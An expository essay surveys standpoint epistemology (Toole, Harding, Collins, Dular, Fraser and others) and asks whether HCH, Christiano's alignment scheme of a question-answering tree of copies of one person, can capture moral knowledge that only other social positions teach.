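# Standpoint epistemology and moral knowledge: can copies of one person know what other lives teach?

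## Standpoint theory and the idea of judging by copies of one person

Standpoint epistemology, or standpoint theory, is a family of views about how a person's place in society affects what they can know. Feminist philosophers and sociologists developed it in the 1970s and 1980s from Marxist ideas about class. Its best-known and most disputed claim is that people in subordinated positions, such as workers, women, Black people and disabled people, are often better placed than others to understand the social order that subordinates them. Some of what they come to understand is moral, for instance that an arrangement most people take for granted is unjust.

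HCH ("Humans Consulting HCH") is an idea from AI alignment, the field that tries to get AI systems to act on what people want. It defines a person's best judgment as the output of an enormous tree of copies of that person, who ask one another questions. Standpoint theory and HCH developed separately, and no published work seems to apply standpoint theory to HCH by name. But the two are relevant to each other, because if people can learn some moral lessons only by living certain lives, a tree of copies of one person may lack those lessons however large it gets.

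### Four theses

Tilton (2024), in *That's Above My Paygrade*, starts from an everyday case. Suppose you want to know whether a philosophy department is sexist. A woman who works there will probably give you a more accurate answer than a man who does. Similarly, a person of color will probably be better able to tell you whether the department is hostile to people of color, while a white colleague may readily say that it isn't. Women are better informants about sexism because they are in a better position to tell whether it is at work, and how much, not because they are cleverer or more honest than men. Standpoint theorists build on cases like this with four claims, though not every theorist accepts all of them.

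The least controversial claim is the situated knowledge thesis, which holds that a person's social position shapes and limits what that person knows. Social position is someone's place in relations of power (many of the philosophers call it "social location"). In *Why Standpoint Matters*, Wylie (2003) says that it affects people through the material conditions of their lives, the work and relationships they enter, and the concepts available to them for interpreting both.

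Toole (2019), in *From Standpoint Epistemology to Epistemic Oppression*, states the thesis more exactly. For some propositions p, whether a person can come to know p depends partly on social facts about that person that epistemologists have not usually counted as bearing on truth. The thesis is limited to some propositions because a person's class, for example, doesn't determine whether they can know that seven is prime. Toole gives an example from her own life. In her last year of high school, a recruiter from a historically Black college came to offer her a scholarship, met her, handed over a packet and left at once. Toole was hurt but couldn't say quite what had happened. She guessed afterwards that the recruiter had not expected a light-skinned biracial woman. She understood what kind of event it had been only when she came across the word "colorism", Alice Walker's term for favoring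 or slighting people of the same race by their skin color. She then began to notice similar events.

Milanovich (2025), in *Distinguishing Situated Knowledge and Standpoint Theory*, borrows another of Toole's cases. Elsabeth and Janie attend a college in a tall Manhattan building, and both have classes on the upper floors. Elsabeth uses a wheelchair, so she has to wait for the elevator, and then often for somebody to open a door for her, because her floor has no automatic door buttons. When the college sends out an accessibility survey, Elsabeth answers that the building isn't accessible and lists specific improvements. Janie answers that she doesn't know of any problem and that things seem fine to her. Janie is being honest, and she need not be callous to answer this way, since she has never had a reason in her daily life to think about doors.

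Milanovich distinguishes social position from identity labels. Night-shift workers and bus riders also have a social position. If Elsabeth hired a full-time assistant, the assistant would run into the same obstacles and gradually learn much of what Elsabeth knows.

The most disputed claim is the epistemic advantage thesis, which some writers call the inversion thesis. It holds that subordinated people are better placed to know some things, above all about their own subordination. Tilton collects the reasons theorists have given for it. Subordinated people may have better evidence or a stronger incentive to look for it. They may develop concepts that make things clearer, or take seriously a hypothesis that others overlook. Some theorists add that subordinated people's accounts are better suited to imagining more just social relations.

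Wylie illustrates several of these with a detective novel, Barbara Neely's *Blanche on the Lam*. Blanche, a Black domestic worker in North Carolina, works for a rich white family that is covering up a murder. They talk in front of her as if she weren't there. She cleans up their messes, takes out their garbage and runs their errands, so she sees evidence that few of their white neighbors would ever see. When she gets stuck, she goes to Miz Minnie, who knows the Black community and through it a great deal about the white one. Her living also depends on reading her employers' characters quickly and correctly, which they have never had to do with her. Because the novel is fiction, it illustrates how an advantage could arise but isn't evidence of how often one does. Wylie also describes limits to such advantages. Workers in a Mexican border factory know intimately how managers squeeze work out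 of them, but may not know what movements of capital brought the factory to their district. Oppression also often includes poor schooling, which deprives people of some of the tools they would need to explain their oppression.

Standpoint theorists reject the automatic privilege thesis, the idea that subordination makes people wise, though a reader could easily take that idea from Blanche. Tilton argues that the thesis is implausible on its face, does not explain how being marginalized would lead to knowing more, and can't account for people who sincerely believe the ideology that keeps them down. Wylie doubts that anyone who defended standpoint theory as a theory of knowledge ever held the thesis.

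They replace it with the achievement thesis, which distinguishes a perspective from a standpoint. A perspective is what a person tends to notice and believe because of their social position. A standpoint is a critical understanding of how the social order works, which people have to work for, usually together with others. The philosopher Sandra Harding wrote in 1991 that anyone can get a perspective by "opening one's eyes", but a standpoint takes struggle (quoted in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Feminist Standpoint Theory*).

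Milanovich thinks that, on the facts given, Elsabeth does not have a standpoint. Her survey answers are better than Janie's, but she got them by moving through the building, without analyzing why it is like that or why the college considers it normal. With a standpoint, she might ask whether the problem extends to the curbs and buses on her way in. She might come to see any shame she feels about her body as imposed by a cultural ideal. Or she might notice that trans students also need a safe and accessible bathroom, and work with them. Milanovich adds that Elsabeth could not do this through reflection alone, because understanding one's own position means understanding how it relates to other people's.

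The line is less sharp in practice than in the definitions. Wylie describes how archaeologists, most of them women, began in the late 1980s to ask questions about gender that their field had ignored. Nearly half of the attendees at the first conference on the subject, in 1989, disavowed any connection with feminism. They had no feminist standpoint in the strict sense, yet the arrival of many women in a very masculine discipline was enough to unsettle some of its assumptions.

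The philosopher Liam Kofi Bright, a dissenter within the tradition, worries that calling a standpoint an achievement lets people with doctorates decide in advance what the oppressed "really" think. According to Milanovich, Bright would define a group's standpoint as whatever would win a hypothetical majority vote among the marginalized people affected by the question. Milanovich replies that misinformation and noxious propaganda can win majorities in any group, including marginalized ones. That seems right, but it doesn't firmly answer Bright's question about who decides whether a standpoint has been achieved.

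The last claim, which Tilton calls the methodological imperative, is that at least some inquiry should start from the lives of subordinated people. Harding (1993), in *Rethinking Standpoint Epistemology*, gives the fullest account of what this involves. She writes that marginalized lives supply the problems and the research agenda, "not the solutions". In her example, which comes from the sociologist Dorothy Smith, someone who starts from women's lives notices that looking after the bodies of children, old people and men falls mainly to women, and that this frees some men to spend their time on abstract work. That person can then ask why this happens and how it affects the economy, the family and the state. A good part of the answer may lie in the decisions of people at the center who do none of this care. Harding holds that anyone can start thinking from marginalized lives, and that no single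 life is the ideal starting point, so inquirers have to turn to all the lives that a society marginalizes, in all their variety.

### From Hegel's bondsman to the outsider within

Standpoint theorists usually trace their idea to a few pages of Hegel. In the chapter of *The Phenomenology of Mind* on lordship and bondage, Hegel argues that self-consciousness exists only through recognition by another self-consciousness, and describes a master and a bondsman in an unequal version of that relation. On the usual reading, the bondsman struggles against the master and shapes the world through his labor, and so gains a freedom of mind and an understanding of the relationship that the master lacks. Hegel may not have meant this as social theory. As the Cambridge Blog notes, Marxists, not Marx himself, made the reversal of master and bondsman a central message of the book, and some recent scholars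 deny that the chapter concerns social practices at all. The ancestry therefore depends partly on how later readers used Hegel, but this doesn't weaken the standpoint theorists' arguments.

Marx and Engels applied the idea to the industrial worker instead of the bondsman, and the Hungarian Marxist Georg Lukács gave it its strongest form in *History & Class Consciousness*. For Lukács, the working class's understanding of itself is "simultaneously the objective understanding of the nature of society". In his account, owners can believe that they direct their own lives, but workers who try to believe the same find it contradicted every day, and recognizing that it is false is a matter of life and death for them.

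In *The Feminist Standpoint* (1983), the political theorist Nancy Hartsock kept this structure but replaced Marx's wage work with housework and raising children. She argued that if two groups lead materially opposed lives, each will tend to see the world as an inversion of what the other sees, and the rulers' vision will be "both partial and perverse". She quoted a novel in which a woman called Mira, washing a toilet that three males use, reflects that this is what it means to come face to face with necessity. In *The self-undermining of feminist standpoint theory* (2025), the critic Amod Lele points to a consequence of the argument. If the standpoint comes from the work a person does each day, a rich, childless woman with servants would have little access to it, and a single father too poor to hire help would have a great deal.

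Hartsock later wrote of standpoints in the plural, conceding that her first version had not properly accounted for race and class. Lele thinks this change undermined her argument, because material conditions such as toilets and wages had given a reason to expect one group to see more, and no such condition unites all marginalized groups. This objection is stronger against theories that rest entirely on labor than against Toole, who separately argues that groups develop concepts for the experiences they actually have. In a further post, *Being marginalized doesn't make you smarter* (2026), Lele grants that marginalized groups' perspectives are different and underrepresented, and that researchers should make sure to include them, but he denies that they are inherently better. Even that concession raises a question about HCH, since a tree of copies represents only one life.

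Later writers return most often to the "outsider within," a figure supplied by the sociologist Patricia Hill Collins. *Learning from the Outsider Within* (Collins 1986) begins with Black women who worked in white homes, as almost 60 percent of employed Black American women did in 1940. They raised their employers' children and heard the family's secrets, but knew they would never belong. Many of the women describe learning that their employers' standing came mostly from the advantages of racism and owed little to talent or intellect, a factual discovery with obvious moral significance. Collins also retells an episode from the fieldwork of Judith Rollins, who worked as a domestic for six months. Rollins was eating lunch in the kitchen when her employers began a conversation as though the room were empty. She took out a pad and wrote field notes for ten minutes, finished eating and went back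 to work, and they showed no sign of having seen her.

Collins then applies the idea to her own profession. A Black woman who trains as a sociologist learns the discipline's habits of thought but also remembers a life that doesn't fit them. She notices anomalies in its findings, which omit Black women or misrepresent them. For example, when sociologists attribute Black women's poverty to low motivation, she knows what discrimination her mother and grandmother faced. White male colleagues, whose lives match the field's assumptions more closely, have less reason to notice these anomalies.

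Harding turned this into advice for researchers. She also made the awkward observation that the tradition's founders reasoned from lives they had not led. Hegel was not a slave, and Marx, Engels and Lukács did not do the kind of labor from which they told others to start thinking. Harding welcomes this because it means that men can start from women's lives and white people from Black people's. It is also the main evidence within the tradition that a person may be able to think past his own position. But Harding says such a thinker depends on marginalized people, since they and "those who listen attentively to them" find the faults in the dominant accounts.

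### Hugh and his copies

Paul Christiano (2018) describes HCH in *Humans Consulting HCH*, a short text he first posted in January 2016. He asks the reader to imagine a man called Hugh who owns a machine that answers any question by perfectly imitating the answer Hugh would give if he had the machine to consult. When Hugh asks it a question, he is in effect asking a copy of himself, who also has the machine and can ask a further copy, and so on.

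A little notation makes the circle visible. Write H(q, M) for the answer Hugh gives to question q when he can consult a machine M. Then HCH is a machine M such that

M(q) = H(q, M) for every question q.

M stands on both sides of the equation, which is the same joke as the acronym.

Richard Kennaway, commenting on Christiano's text, asked how the process ever stops. If Hugh responds to a question by handing it to the machine, every copy will do the same and no one will do any work. Another commenter, Vaniver, answered that it depends on Hugh's policy. Suppose Hugh answers a question himself whenever he can, and otherwise splits it into smaller questions, consults the machine on each, and combines the results. The copies follow the same policy, so at some depth the questions become easy enough to answer outright, and the copies pass their answers back up. Hugh can also send down a note of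 how many times a question has been split, in case the copies start going in circles, and a copy who can't make progress can report that as its answer. Vaniver's example is a mathematician who can't prove a conjecture but would know how to if he had three lemmas, and who sets a copy to work on each.

Moral questions split as well. Put Janie in Hugh's place, and suppose someone asks her tree whether the college wrongs any of its students by the way the building is laid out. The Janie at the top can't say offhand, so she breaks the question up, and two of her copies do the same with their shares:

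- A. What does a student have to do to get from the street to a class upstairs?
- B. For which students is any of those steps hard?
  - B1. What differences between people's bodies affect how they get around a building?
  - B2. For each of these, where on the route would such a person get stuck?
- C. When does an obstacle in a building wrong somebody?
  - C1. What would it cost the college to remove it?
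  - C2. What does it cost a person to meet it every day?

The copy with question A lists the street door, the lobby, the stairs, escalator and elevator, the corridor and the classroom door. The top Janie attaches this list to question B. One copy under B thinks of wheelchairs, crutches, blindness and a bad heart. Another imagines taking the wheelchair along the route step by step and immediately identifies the stairs and the escalator as obstacles. The copies under C weigh the cost of building work against a student's daily trouble. The copies return their answers, and the top Janie may well conclude that the college wrongs some of its students.

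That is much better than "things seem fine", and she got there with no new information, just by thinking methodically about something she had never considered. But two places in the tree still look weak. The copy with B2 might not think of the missing door button, because every Janie in the tree has pushed doors open all her life. The copy with C2 has to decide how much weight to give to waiting for a stranger, day after day, to get into a classroom. She can draw only on Janie's own experience of waiting for things and whatever Janie has heard or read.

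The template is the actual person being copied. A commenter named Rafael Harth pointed out that HCH is a family of schemes with two settings, which he wrote as subscripts, h for the human and t for the time each copy has to think, not counting time spent waiting for an answer. Raising t or letting the tree grow deeper adds thinking, but only changing h brings in the experience of a different life.

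Another commenter, cousin_it, proposed a limited tree with ten levels, in which each copy thinks for one day and may send ten questions down to the next level. That comes to 1,111,111,111 copies and about three million years of one person's thinking. Christiano guessed that such a tree might get roughly from no calculus to general relativity, at least if the copies could also pass one another pointers to longer material. He said this "Depends on the human" and added that most people are less optimistic. cousin_it was less optimistic too, and remarked that a day isn't long enough to become fluent even in calculus. Whoever is right about the physics, the copies would still lack experiences the template never had, such as spending a morning waiting for someone to open a door.

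Christiano thought HCH was the best available way to specify precisely "a human's enlightened judgment". Philosophers call such a definition an idealization. It identifies what someone should believe or value with what they would conclude under better conditions for thinking. In HCH, those conditions are time and an unlimited supply of like-minded assistants. Nobody can build HCH itself, but Christiano described versions that people could build, such as one in which a prediction algorithm guesses what a human would say after consulting that same algorithm. He hoped these versions would stay faithful to the human's enlightened judgment, as HCH itself might evaluate it.

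Christiano wrote that HCH had "plenty of problems" but that he knew of nothing better. One problem, raised in the comments, is that if the questions don't get steadily smaller, more than one machine can satisfy the equation above, and some of the solutions could be bad. cousin_it imagined a "universal answer" that brainwashes whoever reads it into returning the same answer. Christiano agreed that there would be a whole class of solutions and that someone would have to rule out the bad ones. He also saw a tension between safety and ability, because a more guarded Hugh makes the system less capable. And his hope depended on the human being "suitably prudent and wise". Standpoint theory gives a reason to ask whether prudence and wisdom are enough, since Janie could have both and still not know about the door.

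### What the objection needs

A standpoint theorist who wanted to argue that HCH falls short as an account of enlightened moral judgment would need three claims, and all of them have to be true:

1. Some moral knowledge depends on social position.
2. People who have it cannot fully pass it on to others through study, imagination or testimony.
3. The tree has no other way to get it.

The first of these goes further than most of the cases above. Whether a floor has door buttons is a question of fact, and Collins and Harding were writing mainly about sociology and science. Someone could accept everything they say about who notices what and still hold that, once the facts are known, Janie is as good a judge of right and wrong as Elsabeth. The objection works only if a subordinated life teaches something about what matters morally, or how much it matters, beyond facts that any decent person would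 respond to in the same way.

Standpoint theorists disagree about how far knowledge gained from a social position can be passed on to people outside it. If Janie could learn all that Elsabeth knows from moral testimony (being told by Elsabeth that an act or practice is wrong), or by reading and imagining enough, then position affects only who finds out first. Tilton examines a closely related claim, the strong epistemic disadvantage thesis, on which socially dominant people cannot escape serious ignorance about oppression they don't suffer. It follows from the premises that only people in a marginalized position can achieve the matching standpoint and that anyone without the standpoint faces strong limits on what they can know. Tilton finds support for both premises in the literature but rejects the conclusion, because she thinks dominant people who put in the work can achieve the standpoint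 too. Much depends on whether the advantage is contingent, so that outsiders could in principle catch up, or whether nobody without the relevant experience could ever fully catch up.

The claim about the tree has to be separate, because outsiders who learn such things mostly learn them with other people. Elsabeth's assistant learns by accompanying her. The critical work that Milanovich describes needs people in different positions who can compare those positions. The copies in a tree have only one another to talk to, and they all occupy the template's position. If they held the kind of vote that Bright recommends, the template's opinion would win, probably unanimously. Anything the copies know about other lives has to come from what the template had seen, heard or read before the copying, from what they can work out from that, or from material that somebody attaches to the question.

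## Arguments that subordinated people have more moral knowledge

### Social facts and moral facts

Elsabeth's complaint about her college involves three kinds of facts. The first is how the college works, such as which floors have door buttons and who decided not to pay for more. The second is what it is like to wait for a stranger to open a door, day after day. The third is whether the college wrongs her. Someone could know a lot about one kind and little about the others, and most standpoint theorists have argued mainly about the first.

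Toole (2023), in *Standpoint Epistemology and Epistemic Peerhood*, asks whether a contractor without disabilities or a disabled person is better placed to redesign a city block so that disabled people can use it. To explain her answer, she borrows the idea of epistemic peers from philosophers who study disagreement. Peers have equally good evidence and reason equally well from it. Toole defines an epistemic advantage as doing better than others on either count. Subordinated people may do better on both, because their position can shape their habits of attention as well as the evidence they meet. But Toole thinks their advantage is in understanding oppression and how it works. She compares them to doctors and mechanics, and a mechanic's knowledge of engines gives him no special authority on whether you ought to be driving.

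In *Epistemic Oppression and Epistemic Privilege* (1999), Miranda Fricker argues that powerful people have an unfair advantage in shaping how everyone understands the social world. This is again a claim about social understanding, not about right and wrong.

Pierson and Gibert, in *Rachel Fraser*, an episode of their bioethics podcast, asked the philosopher Rachel Fraser whether standpoint theory covers moral knowledge at all. Fraser answered that Lukács would probably have regarded the whole category as a bourgeois delusion, but that it matters much more to most contemporary feminist epistemologists. She then distinguished basic moral knowledge, which is knowledge of general principles, from derivative moral knowledge, which people get by applying a principle to a case. For example:

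- Principle: it is wrong to treat a colleague as an inferior.
- Fact: that remark treated her as an inferior.
- Conclusion: that remark was wrong.

Fraser said that women may be no better than men at knowing the principle but much better at recognizing the remarks that violate it. If so, women will reach true conclusions more often from the same principle.

Fraser's other example is pregnancy. As a child, she had no real sense that pregnancy is burdensome and grueling. Someone who still lacks that sense may judge abortion impermissible because they are missing a relevant fact about what pregnancy is like to live through, which people who have been pregnant know.

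This is the easiest way to argue from social knowledge to moral knowledge, and it is hard to object to. But it makes the moral advantage depend entirely on the factual one. An outsider who understood the facts would gain the same moral knowledge, and Janie's copies would only need the right information included with their question. A stronger argument has to show that subordinated people are also better at judging what the facts mean morally.

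### Dular's four skills

In *Standpoint Moral Epistemology*, Dular (2023) argues that marginalized people have an advantage in moral knowledge overall. She explicitly includes moral facts other than those about what is wrong with systems of domination.

She argues in two stages. The first connects marginalization with morality by way of feminist ethics and non-ideal ethics, which asks what people owe one another in a world that is already unjust. In the second stage she argues that marginalized people are more likely to have several skills that moral knowledge requires:

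- Evidence: they have better access to evidence, in a broad sense, that bears on moral questions.
- Sorting: they are better at telling morally relevant considerations from irrelevant ones.
- Significance: they are better at judging how much weight a piece of evidence should have.
- Conceptual competency: they are better at using the concepts that bear on moral questions.

To see how these differ, suppose Elsabeth's college calls a meeting about her survey answers. Elsabeth reports that her floor has no door buttons and that she often waits in the corridor, which is evidence nobody else in the room had. The dean replies that nearly all students are satisfied with the building, and Janie thinks this is a fair point. Elsabeth points out that the satisfaction of people who can open the doors is irrelevant to what the college owes people who can't, so she has sorted relevant from irrelevant facts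 better than Janie has. Janie thinks of the waiting as two minutes, but Elsabeth thinks of it as depending on a stranger's goodwill every day for four years, and gives it more weight. Finally, the dean calls door buttons a special favor. Because Elsabeth has the concept of accessibility, she can describe the missing button as part of how the college treats her, while the dean sees it as bad luck that the college might kindly relieve.

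Access to evidence adds little to what Fraser described, since Elsabeth can share her evidence at the meeting. The other skills, sorting and weighing that evidence, add more. The dean and Janie hear everything Elsabeth has to report and can still get the answer wrong, because they count something irrelevant or give something important too little weight. These failures of moral judgment would be hard for a tree of copies to correct, because every Janie in it sorts and weighs evidence the same way.

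The advantage Dular describes is only a tendency. Walter and Mossner (2026), in *Standpoint Epistemology and the Value of Emotions*, quote her as saying that a privileged standpoint is "much easier and therefore much more likely" for marginalized people to achieve. They also quote her as tracing marginalized groups' understanding to their embodied experience broadly, whereas Hartsock traced it to women's labor. This makes her argument less vulnerable to Lele's objection that no single kind of work unites all marginalized groups, but it also makes it harder to say exactly which experiences produce this understanding.

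The generality of the claim is the hardest part to accept, but it becomes more plausible if much of morality concerns dependence, care and the use of power over other people, as many feminist philosophers think. Someone who has spent her life on the weaker side of such relations would then have had practice in a large part of morality. For example, a doctor may wonder whether to hide a bad prognosis from a patient for the patient's own good. The question needn't involve any oppressed group, but a person who has often had others decide things "for her own good" may see at once what the patient stands to lose. It is much less clear how the same practice would help her judge what we owe to people who will live in three hundred years, or whether it is wrong to break a promise to someone who has died.

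Boey (2022), in *Moral Expertise, Marginalisation, & Deference*, argues that expertise in a particular area of morality typically comes from experience with the concrete world. If so, subordinated people's advantage in moral knowledge would vary by subject. Disabled people would tend to be experts on the moral questions that disability raises, and on related questions their experience prepares them for. But positions of power also provide concrete moral experience, such as sentencing people as a judge or having to lay off half a department as a manager.

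Gibert raised a related worry with Fraser. Hegel's master has free time that the bondsman lacks, and may spend it building a state or writing books, so it seems he should come to know more about those things. Fraser replied that it depends on how bad the master's concepts are. Chemists once explained burning by phlogiston, a substance that doesn't exist, and no amount of time and money would have given them a correct theory as long as they kept that concept. If the master's concepts are equally bad, his leisure won't help him understand what he is doing.

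This argument proves rather too much as a defense of Dular's broad conclusion. Fraser herself described how feminists introduced the concept of sexual harassment by appealing to ideas about dignity and equality that many people without feminist commitments already held. Those people's moral concepts were incomplete in a way that harmed women, but feminists could still build on them. The case supports the view that subordinated people often add to a society's moral concepts, but not the view that everyone else's concepts are useless.

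### From unease to judgment

Some feminist philosophers think this advantage depends on feeling as well as on information and skill. In 1989 Alison Jaggar introduced the term "outlaw emotions" for emotions that clash with a society's dominant perceptions and values. Walter and Mossner give the example of a woman who receives a sexist "compliment". She has learned to believe that she ought to feel flattered, but she feels a vague unease that won't go away.

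Sodoma (2024) discusses such a case in *Testimony of Oppression and the Limits of Empathy*. Alice is waiting for her friends in a bar. A man she doesn't know walks up, looks her up and down, says "Nice dress" in a suggestive tone and goes on to his table. Alice feels self-conscious, uneasy and angry.

Anger suggests, but doesn't establish, that something about a situation is offensive. It gives Alice a reason to ask whether it really was. It also helps her answer, by keeping her attention on details such as the look and the tone, and by bringing back memories of similar situations. With those in mind, she recognizes the remark as part of a pattern that includes harassment, objectification and violence against women. She concludes that it was sexist and that her anger was appropriate.

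Sodoma's argument depends on the memories because she thinks no remark is sexist by itself. Oppression consists of many injustices that work together to limit what members of a group can do. Marilyn Frye compared it to a cage, which an observer can't recognize by looking at one wire. A male friend who arrived five minutes later and heard only about the dress would likewise know too little to recognize the oppression.

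"Sexist" is also what philosophers call a thick term, one that both describes and evaluates. When Alice judges that the remark was sexist, she has already moved from a social fact to an evaluation. Sodoma leaves open whether the evaluation is specifically moral. It seems natural to call it moral, at least once Alice thinks the man shouldn't have treated her that way.

Suppose Alice had grown up believing that such remarks are compliments. Nothing she believed would have led her to question this one, and reasoning carefully from her beliefs would have confirmed that she had no complaint. Her feeling about the remark is what made her question it. This matters for HCH because the copies mostly reason from what the template already believes. They can have feelings about what they imagine, but the template's beliefs have helped shape what they imagine.

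The same process can go wrong. A manager whose junior colleague corrects him in a meeting may feel angry, dwell on her tone, remember other times when people failed to respect him, and become sure that she insulted him. Sodoma says that an emotion is appropriate when its object really has the features the emotion suggests, and she deliberately concentrates on cases in which it does. Her example therefore shows how a sound reaction can grow into knowledge, but not how Alice can distinguish a sound reaction from one like the manager's. People must make that distinction partly by comparing notes with others, which is one reason Toole gives so much importance to consciousness-raising, in which people examine their experiences together. Toole compares it to the training that makes someone an expert.

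Uma Narayan rejects what she calls the "Dumb View" of emotions. She holds that oppressed people's emotional responses not only prompt useful questions but are also part of their knowledge of oppression. If anger only led Alice to the truth about the remark, somebody else could reach the same truth another way, perhaps through statistics on harassment. But if the feeling is part of the knowledge, a person who accepts every true sentence about the remark and feels nothing still lacks part of Alice's knowledge.

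The best candidate for that something is a grasp of how bad the treatment was. A person can know that humiliation is bad, and even that it is worse than a stubbed toe, without appreciating how much we should give up to prevent it. This grasp is close to what Dular calls significance. Walter and Mossner defend a strong version of Narayan's idea, and Vanello's *Being Wronged and Understanding Moral Wrongness* concerns the distinctive understanding that people may get from being wronged themselves. But people who feel strongly about a wrong they have suffered may give it too much weight against other wrongs, and the argument from emotion doesn't rule this out.

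### Whether subordination distorts judgment

One objection is that oppression damages subordinated people's judgment. The philosopher José Medina thinks that, on the whole, it does more damage to the judgment of those who benefit. Engelstad (2025) explains in *Epistemic Hopelessness and Other Vices of Oppression* that, on Medina's view, privileged people tend to become arrogant, lazy and closed-minded about knowledge. Others have always treated them as credible, so they rarely discover their mistakes. They can get by without knowing much about things like housework. The world mostly behaves as they expect, so they see little point in changing their minds. Subordinated people tend toward humility, curiosity and open-mindedness, because few people defer to them and they often have to predict what more powerful people will do next.

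Engelstad doubts that virtue and vice divide so neatly. She cites the psychologist John Jost, who found that 40 or 50 percent of people in disadvantaged groups, and sometimes more, implicitly favor a more advantaged group over their own. Poor people, for instance, implicitly rate rich people more favorably than they rate other poor people. A surprising number of marginalized people also hold beliefs that justify the social order that marginalizes them.

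There are understandable reasons for this. The philosopher Susan Brison writes of women who blame themselves for being assaulted, because it can hurt less to think they did something wrong than to think that anyone might attack them at any time for being women. Challenging the social order also carries risks, such as losing the support of disapproving relatives, and these risks are most serious for people in precarious positions. It takes effort too. Someone with two jobs and a sick child may not have the energy to work out what is wrong with the labor market, and Engelstad cites experiments in which people who were overloaded or short of time leaned toward conservative values.

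Engelstad adds a vice that she thinks is specific to marginalized people, "epistemic hopelessness". It is a kind of despair about knowing, which she traces to the ways oppression shapes a person's character. If she is right, the experiences that are supposed to make people curious can also make them give up.

She doesn't reject Medina's claim that there is an advantage, but proposes that the virtues become reliably available to marginalized people through collective effort and are therefore best understood as virtues of groups. This fits the achievement thesis well. It also means that one subordinated person alone is a less dependable judge than the examples of Blanche or Elsabeth might suggest. Making Elsabeth the template of an HCH tree would bring in her experience, but if she were tired and discouraged, all her copies would be too.

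Dular and Ward concede much less in *The Harms of the Internalized Oppression Worry*. Internalized oppression is the absorption of prejudices and stereotypes about one's own group. Dular and Ward have noticed that when someone defends the epistemic advantage thesis, a listener or referee very often replies that internalized oppression exists, as though that settled the matter. They find the same move in philosophical work on autonomy. Paul Benson describes a good student who puts great effort into her makeup, hair and figure, and he calls her desires "deformed". Thomas Hill describes a "deferential housewife" whose happiness comes from believing that she serves her husband well. Cases like Hill's suggest that people can adapt to a bad situation until they no longer see anything wrong with it.

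Dular and Ward's first reply is that such examples show only that internalized oppression sometimes happens. To conclude that oppressed people in general judge badly, a philosopher would need evidence about how common it is, and the philosophers they criticize don't supply any. They also argue that people in dominant positions are much more likely to accept oppressive norms. Some women believe that a woman's value lies in her looks, but many more men do. (They offer this as common sense, without figures.)

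Their last reply is that people may follow an oppressive norm they don't believe in. A woman may leave her job to raise children because childcare is expensive and her husband earns more, without thinking that women belong at home. Narayan describes women who veil as part of a bargain that brings them other benefits. Other people play dumb to learn things. These are good reasons not to infer people's beliefs from their behavior, but they apply equally to inferring insight from it.

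Dular and Ward are right about the logic, but Engelstad has evidence about how common the problem is. Still, Jost's percentages are a weaker objection than they first appear. The epistemic advantage thesis compares groups, so a high rate of bias among poor people doesn't refute it unless rich people do at least as well on the same question. People can also have insight despite implicit bias. W. E. B. Du Bois wrote that Black Americans saw themselves both through their own eyes and through those of a contemptuous white society, which he called double-consciousness. A test of implicit bias might well detect the contempt in such a person, but several standpoint theorists think this same double view helps oppressed people notice what others miss.

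The evidence that many disadvantaged people consciously defend the social order is more damaging. It means that nobody can find out what an injustice consists in just by asking the people who suffer it, though it doesn't show that they know less than the people above them.

### Disagreement among subordinated people

Subordinated people also disagree with one another. Fraser brought up abortion, where a person's gender is a very poor guide to their view. This should surprise someone who thinks both that the pro-choice view is correct and that women have special moral insight into such matters.

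Standpoint theorists usually answer with the achievement thesis. They say that women who oppose abortion have a woman's social position but have not achieved a feminist standpoint. Fraser finds this frustrating. She said that people recite the thesis "very piously" but give few details of what the struggle for a standpoint involves, so it can look like a device for explaining away counterexamples. Her frustration is justified if the only sign that a woman has achieved the standpoint is that she holds the expected view. Standpoint theorists need some other sign, such as whether she has taken part in consciousness-raising or can explain how the relevant institutions work.

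Fraser's distinction between basic and derivative moral knowledge suggests a better answer, though she didn't apply it to this point. A woman who has had four children and opposes abortion knows how grueling pregnancy is. She probably disagrees with pro-choice women about the moral status of the fetus. Experience of pregnancy could give women on both sides an advantage over most men in knowing how much a ban would demand of women, but not in knowing the moral status of the fetus. The poll results would then be unsurprising, but the advantage would be narrower than Dular thinks.

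Hartsock's later view also runs into this problem. When she replaced a single feminist standpoint with many, she drew on the Chicana theorist Gloria Anzaldúa, whom Lele quotes in *The self-undermining of feminist standpoint theory*. Anzaldúa wrote of "la facultad", a capacity to see the structures beneath the surface of social life. She thought it strongest in the people whom others pounce on most, among them women, gay people of all races, dark-skinned people, outcasts and foreigners. These groups make up most of humanity. A gay teacher and a devout refugee may both have la facultad and still disagree completely over what a school should teach about sex.

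Sodoma's version of the advantage handles such cases more easily. She describes it as local because it concerns a group's own oppression, contingent because it depends on what people make of their experience, and indirect because it comes from differences in evidence and motive. The teacher would tend to know more about contempt for gay people, and the refugee more about contempt for refugees, but neither would have special authority over the whole curriculum. A defender of Dular's thesis can't say this without giving up the claim that the advantage extends to morality in general.

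### Who decides whose view is better

The remaining objection is called the bias paradox. Standpoint theorists say that everyone judges from some social position and nobody has a neutral view, but also that some standpoints are better than others. If they rank standpoints by a neutral measure, there is a neutral view after all. If they use their favored standpoint's own measure, the argument is circular.

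The circularity is more direct for moral knowledge, because people seem to need moral knowledge to work out whom to ask for it. Sodoma defines oppression as persistent and systematic injustice or disadvantage that people suffer as members of a group, and she notes that not every grievance qualifies. A landlord may feel oppressed by rent control, but to say that his tenants are oppressed and he isn't, someone must already know something about justice.

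One could identify subordinated people without making any moral judgment, by looking only at who has the power to fire, evict or arrest whom. But this would also include convicted murderers, who have very little power over anyone. They may know things about prisons that everyone should hear, but few people would infer that they have better moral judgment overall.

According to Fraser, Lukács instead avoided appeals to justice and tried only to expose contradictions in capitalist thinking. Employers treat labor as an abstract commodity, and under capitalism it really is one, but workers also know it as something they do with their bodies, which its price doesn't reflect. Living with this contradiction gives workers a reason to look for a better theory. This method avoids moral premises, but a contradiction shows only that something has to change, and without a moral premise it's hard to say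 what.

Fraser's own reply is that the paradox is an ordinary skeptical problem. We can't prove to a determined skeptic that we aren't brains in vats without assuming something the skeptic doubts. But we can explain how, if the world is roughly as it seems, we come to know about it. Similarly, a standpoint theorist can't develop a theory of whom to trust about society without assuming something about society. But she can start from some claims she takes to be true and explain how the people who made them came to know them. Fraser admits that this looks dogmatic.

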